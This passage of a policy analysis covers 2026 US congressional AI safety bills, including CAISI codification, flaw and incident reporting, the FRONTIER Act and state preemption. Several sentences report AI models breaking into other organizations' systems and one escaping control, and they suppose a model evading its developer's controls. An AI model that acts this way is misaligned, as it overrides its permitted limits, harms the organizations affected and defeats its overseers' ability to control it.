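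The authorization would also outlast the center. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the center would expire at the end of 2031, about nine months before the last authorized fiscal year ended.

The bill has a similar problem with staffing. It would let the commerce secretary hire no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, with pay up to the vice president's salary. The secretary could hire other staff in the ordinary way, but Kratsios told the committee in July that experts in testing can easily earn more at private companies, so the 15 special posts may matter most for recruiting them. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this cap too, but also withdrew it.

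### Would the statute have helped?

The events of 2026 are a harder test of the bill than the 2025 renaming. In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

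CAISI was renamed again in the autumn, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "AI" with "super intelligence." In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

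Two former officials said in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

H.R. 9363 would have prevented only some of this. It would write the center's name and its place inside NIST into law, require the center to report to Congress each year on its budget, goals and staffing gaps, and give the secretary three months to appoint a director. But the bill does not protect a director from being fired. It says the director "may" publish evaluations, so the center could legally publish none. It also explicitly lets the director send assessments directly to OSTP and the National Security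 Council. The officials could still work for the White House in practice while the center formally stayed at NIST. Requiring the center to publish its evaluations, with exceptions for classified and company information, would do more for its independence than making its name permanent.

### Where the bill stands, and why it is late

The last confirmed step for H.R. 9363 is the committee's vote in June. It is unclear whether it has a Senate companion or whether negotiators on the fiscal 2027 defense bill have taken up any of it, although Young said in 2024 that he would reintroduce his own Senate version and would be "happy to call it something else." The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms, but that does not determine how much CAISI gets.

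The unsettled funding level explains the delay better than a lack of floor time does. Obernolte said at the markup that the right sum would become clearer "when we finally get this bill ready for some floor action," so even he did not regard the bill as finished. A jump from $20 million to $100 million might also lose the bill Republican votes. Floor time was less of an obstacle because the suspension procedure is meant for bills like this one, which nobody on the committee opposes, and the House had several months after June to use it.

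The Senate remains an obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than in 2024. Cruz now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill. He previously objected that codifying AISI would entrench Biden's policy, but that objection is harder to make about a center that the Trump administration has renamed twice and wants to codify. Senators also have other plans. In October the committee's senior Democrat published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

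Obernolte may have slowed the bill himself by including CAISI, like NAIRR, in his disputed preemption draft with Trahan. That draft would block many state AI laws for three years, and it gives party leaders a reason to wait for the larger deal, as the Johnson–Schumer package did in 2024. One safety group complained in June that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If neither version passes by early January 2027, supporters will have to start a third attempt in a House that Obernolte's party no longer controls.

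## Voluntary standards, binding rules and the committee's weight in Washington

The tests in H.R. 9363 would be voluntary for companies. The committee's other AI bills also have NIST write definitions, build databases and publish templates that companies can choose whether to use. The committee's limited jurisdiction partly explains this approach, but its leaders have also defended it on its merits and have applied it even to AI incidents.

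### From studying incidents to collecting flaws

Ross, Obernolte and Beyer introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, H.R. 9720, in September 2024. It would have had NIST add AI weaknesses to the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalog of security flaws in software and hardware. NIST would also have brought companies, researchers and agencies together to "consider the development of a process" for voluntary reporting of serious AI incidents, and sent Congress its findings within three years. The bill would not itself have created a reporting system, and one clause denied NIST any new enforcement authority.

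The committee approved H.R. 9720 by voice vote five days after its introduction. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, supported it but wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "substantial artificial intelligence security incident," according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024). Ross admitted that NIST was already struggling with the National Vulnerability Database. Earlier that year, NIST analysts had temporarily stopped adding the background information that makes entries useful. Obernolte promised to fight for "some floor time later this year," according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024), but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

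Ross and Beyer tried again in 2026 with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican. Their new bill, H.R. 9333, goes further than their earlier one on AI flaws. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Ross offered at the June markup, would require NIST to run a voluntary reporting program and create a national database of AI flaws, or adapt an existing one. A university or research institution could maintain the database. A "flaw" would not need to have hurt anyone or involve bad intent, so a researcher who found a way to get a chatbot to give weapons advice could report it before anyone used it.

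*Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Rep. Deborah Ross's office, describes the program as one for AI developers, but the bill's text does not limit it to them. NIST and the groups it consults would work out how to report flaws and which ones belong in the database. The bill sets no penalty for companies that do not report flaws, gives no legal protection to outside researchers who do, and authorizes no money for the work.

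The bill's provisions on incidents, meaning things that have actually gone wrong, have hardly changed since 2024. NIST would still bring people together to consider a voluntary process and assess whether tracking incidents is worth the cost. The main change is that the word "substantial," which Posey had wanted defined, is gone.

### Labels for models and guides for small firms

The committee has taken the same approach to documentation. The READ AI Models Act, H.R. 6461, would direct NIST to run a pilot program to develop templates and guidance for describing how a model was built and tested. Members approved it 35 to 0 after adding a ban on participation by foreign countries of concern, according to the committee's record of the June markup. A 2024 bill from Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, and Lieu had a similar purpose. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee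 Markup*, Lucas compared that bill's standard information on training data, performance and risks to nutrition labels, though food companies are required to print those.

Standard documentation could still be useful. A hospital choosing between two models could compare them more easily if both developers filled in the same template, and large customers could require the template in their contracts. But a developer with something to hide could leave it out or not fill in the template at all.

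The Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act has advanced further than either bill, passing the House in February 2026. The 2024 version would have had NIST develop guidance to help small businesses use AI, according to a committee release reposted by beSpacific (2024). Such guidance might prevent some careless uses of AI, but it has little to do with how the largest developers test their models.

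### The case for leaving it voluntary

At an October 2023 hearing, Chairman Frank Lucas warned that "rushing to regulate this technology" could harm innovation and American leadership (Lucas, *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, 2023). He said the committee had "long embraced" a measured approach, starting with the 2020 act. A year later, he praised nine AI bills for the same restraint (House Science Committee, *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*).

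NIST also has a practical reason to avoid enforcement. It can't order a company to hand over a model or describe a failure, so it depends on engineers choosing to take part and speak candidly. They would probably be more guarded with an agency that could fine their employer. Voluntary guidance is easier to revise than a legal duty, which matters when nobody has settled what counts as an AI incident. Posey's objection would have been much more serious if companies had faced penalties under H.R. 9720's definitions.

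These arguments are stronger for flaws than for incidents. Many people outside a company can find a flaw in its model, and a duty to report every flaw would be hard to define and would overwhelm NIST with reports. Serious incidents should be rarer. Often only the developer knows about one, and it has more reason to stay silent the more embarrassing the incident is.

The events of summer 2026 gave some evidence to supporters of both voluntary standards and binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems without a federal incident-reporting law like the one now before Congress, so voluntary disclosure does happen. But the affected organizations might have noticed those break-ins themselves. If a model evaded its developer's controls without leaving the company's network, there might be no outside witness.

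### What members could not add in June

Lofgren welcomed the ten AI bills that the committee approved in June 2026 but objected to how it had handled them. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), she wrote that Republicans had struck down several Democratic priorities and "completely barred" others from consideration, and that Democrats risked having a bill "thrown out altogether" if they persisted. The priorities she named were data centers, young people's exposure to AI, and a role for community colleges.

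The committee's record of the markup supports part of her complaint. Members voted down a proposal by Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, for up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools. Democrats withdrew amendments on checking users' ages and on sharing screen-time data for parental controls. The record does not list proposals that never came up, so it can't show how many proposals Republicans kept out. Democrats did win some changes, including support for independent AI testing in a workforce bill.

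Democrats wanted NIST and NSF to cover more subjects, mostly with the tools the committee already uses. The withdrawn screen-time amendment called for voluntary standards, and the age-check amendment would have supported technical solutions. The record shows no dispute between the parties over whether to impose binding rules on developers.

### Obernolte's binding bill

Obernolte has supported binding rules outside the committee's own package. On July 23, 2026, he and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party. It covers "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The duties increase with the developer's size:

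- Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a new model, and would report critical safety incidents to the government.
- Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a government-licensed organization to assess their safety work at least every six months.

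A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model.

| | H.R. 9720 (2024) | H.R. 9333 (2026) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
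|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Nobody yet; NIST studies the idea | Nobody yet; NIST studies the idea | Every frontier developer |
| Who reports flaws | Anyone, voluntarily | Anyone, voluntarily | No separate system |
| Who receives the reports | NIST | NIST or a research institution | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Deadline for a company | None | None | 72 hours for critical incidents |
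| Penalty for silence | None | None | Up to $1 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, since its model had escaped control. Under H.R. 9333, reporting the underlying flaw would have been voluntary. The two bills could work together, with H.R. 9333 providing a voluntary database for the many small flaws and the FRONTIER Act requiring companies to report the few serious incidents.

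The FRONTIER Act also has weaknesses. It treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so an optimistic developer could easily argue that a serious risk is acceptable. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall outside the law if developers learned to train them with less computing power.

The Speaker sent the bill to Energy and Commerce first and to the Science Committee second, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's wording made this almost inevitable, because it regulates AI "in interstate and foreign commerce," which is under Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction. The Science Committee still has some influence on the text. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of AI from the 2020 act, and developers' safety plans would have to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" national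 and industry practices. NIST's risk management framework could well qualify, in which case guidance that began as voluntary would affect what companies had to do by law.

### The price of a national standard

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Its three-year preemption would cover state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Roll Call reported that it would override a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said that it would "federalize" safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the national version.

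AI safety groups liked parts of the draft but opposed its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's floor for state AI laws into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. Their objection is strongest on timing, because states would lose some of their powers for three years in exchange for a federal system that the Commerce Department still had to build.

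The sponsors reply that one national set of rules is better than separate state rules. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard meant to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations," so the narrower bill would apparently displace some state rules too. In the same release, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that criticism of the June draft had helped produce "a better bill." Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) says AI safety organizations and industry groups have endorsed the bill.

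The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have moved since its referral in July. In mid-September no AI safety bill had "a critical mass of support," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On September 16 Trahan, Beyer, Obernolte and seven other members urged House leaders to take up the AI bills that committees had already approved. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The Science Committee's ten bills from June probably make up most of the 11.

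House leaders were not persuaded to hurry. Speaker Johnson said of AI companies that week, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax." A committee chair has few ways to overcome such resistance, even when his panel votes unanimously.

### The Senate and the White House

The Senate Commerce Committee has had better access to its chamber's leaders, though this has not yet produced a law on AI safety. In the last Congress it approved a bill on AI innovation and accountability from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In September 2026 Thune, now the majority leader, and Klobuchar were working with Cruz on an AI safety bill that builds on the earlier one, and Cruz said he was trying to arrange a markup.

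The Senate Commerce Committee has an important advantage over the House Science Committee because Thune, who controls the Senate's schedule, helped write the bill. Even so, Thune was unsure whether it would get "any traction," and John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect any AI proposal to be ready for a vote during that autumn's work period. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

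Other members have looked to other agencies and committees. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI. They were pressing leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

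The White House can act without waiting for Congress. Biden's 2023 executive order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within a month. Just before the June 4 draft came out, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. That order was already in effect three weeks later, when the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, which would also offer developers voluntary tests.

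The March 2026 White House framework set out the AI legislation the administration wanted from Congress, with one national policy replacing differing state rules. It has no legal force, but the president's power to veto bills gives him considerable influence over which ones members write. Trump has used that influence mostly to discourage new duties for American AI companies.

House members outside the committee have looked to the president for decisions on AI safety. On September 24 the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to Trump as he met China's president, Xi Jinping, and asked him to lead international work on AI safety standards, including testing and incident reporting with China. The House Science Committee has spent two years on bills that would study incident reporting in the US, but a president can quickly raise the subject with another government.

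In 2026, the White House has had the most effect on federal AI safety policy, partly by acting and partly by discouraging others from acting. The Senate Commerce Committee ranks second in access to power, but not in results. The House Science Committee has approved more AI bills than its leaders can get onto the floor.

### Praise for bills, silence on influence

Outside groups have mostly judged the committee one bill at a time. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy thanked Lucas and Lofgren for "efficient work" and strongly endorsed two of the nine bills in that September's markup, H.R. 9497 and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. BSA (2024) commended the committee's leaders before the same markup. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, asked them to approve the CREATE AI Act. These groups had reason to be polite because they wanted the committee's help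 and expected to need it again.

Neither that praise nor the attacks on the June draft measures how much influence the committee has. The attacks were aimed at Obernolte and Trahan's proposal, which the committee had not approved. The broadest judgments come from the committee's own leaders, who are hardly neutral. Lucas was proud of its measured approach. Lofgren called it "a productive Committee" even while complaining about the markup, but productivity in a committee mostly means approving bills.

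Advocates' spending may be a better guide to their priorities than their press statements. In June 2026 ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan, who sits on Energy and Commerce, to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Bills on voluntary NIST standards seldom attract that kind of campaign, which helps them pass committee votes unanimously but gives party leaders little reason to schedule floor votes on them.

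### A caucus that crosses committee lines

On November 19, 2026, Whitesides, Moran and Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It will develop and endorse safety bills, brief members quickly after AI incidents, and give members "outside the committees of jurisdiction" a way to contribute (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). The founding members include Lofgren, Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu. Seven of the 26 members are Republicans, which Smalley found notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

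The caucus is probably a way to find allies on other committees rather than a sign of lost confidence in the House Science Committee. Whitesides and Beyer both sit on the committee, and Lofgren may soon chair it. A bill that combines testing at NIST, duties for companies and shutdown powers at Homeland Security falls under several committees, and its supporters need allies on each of them. The caucus can't hold a markup or issue a subpoena, so any bill it endorses will still have to go through those committees.
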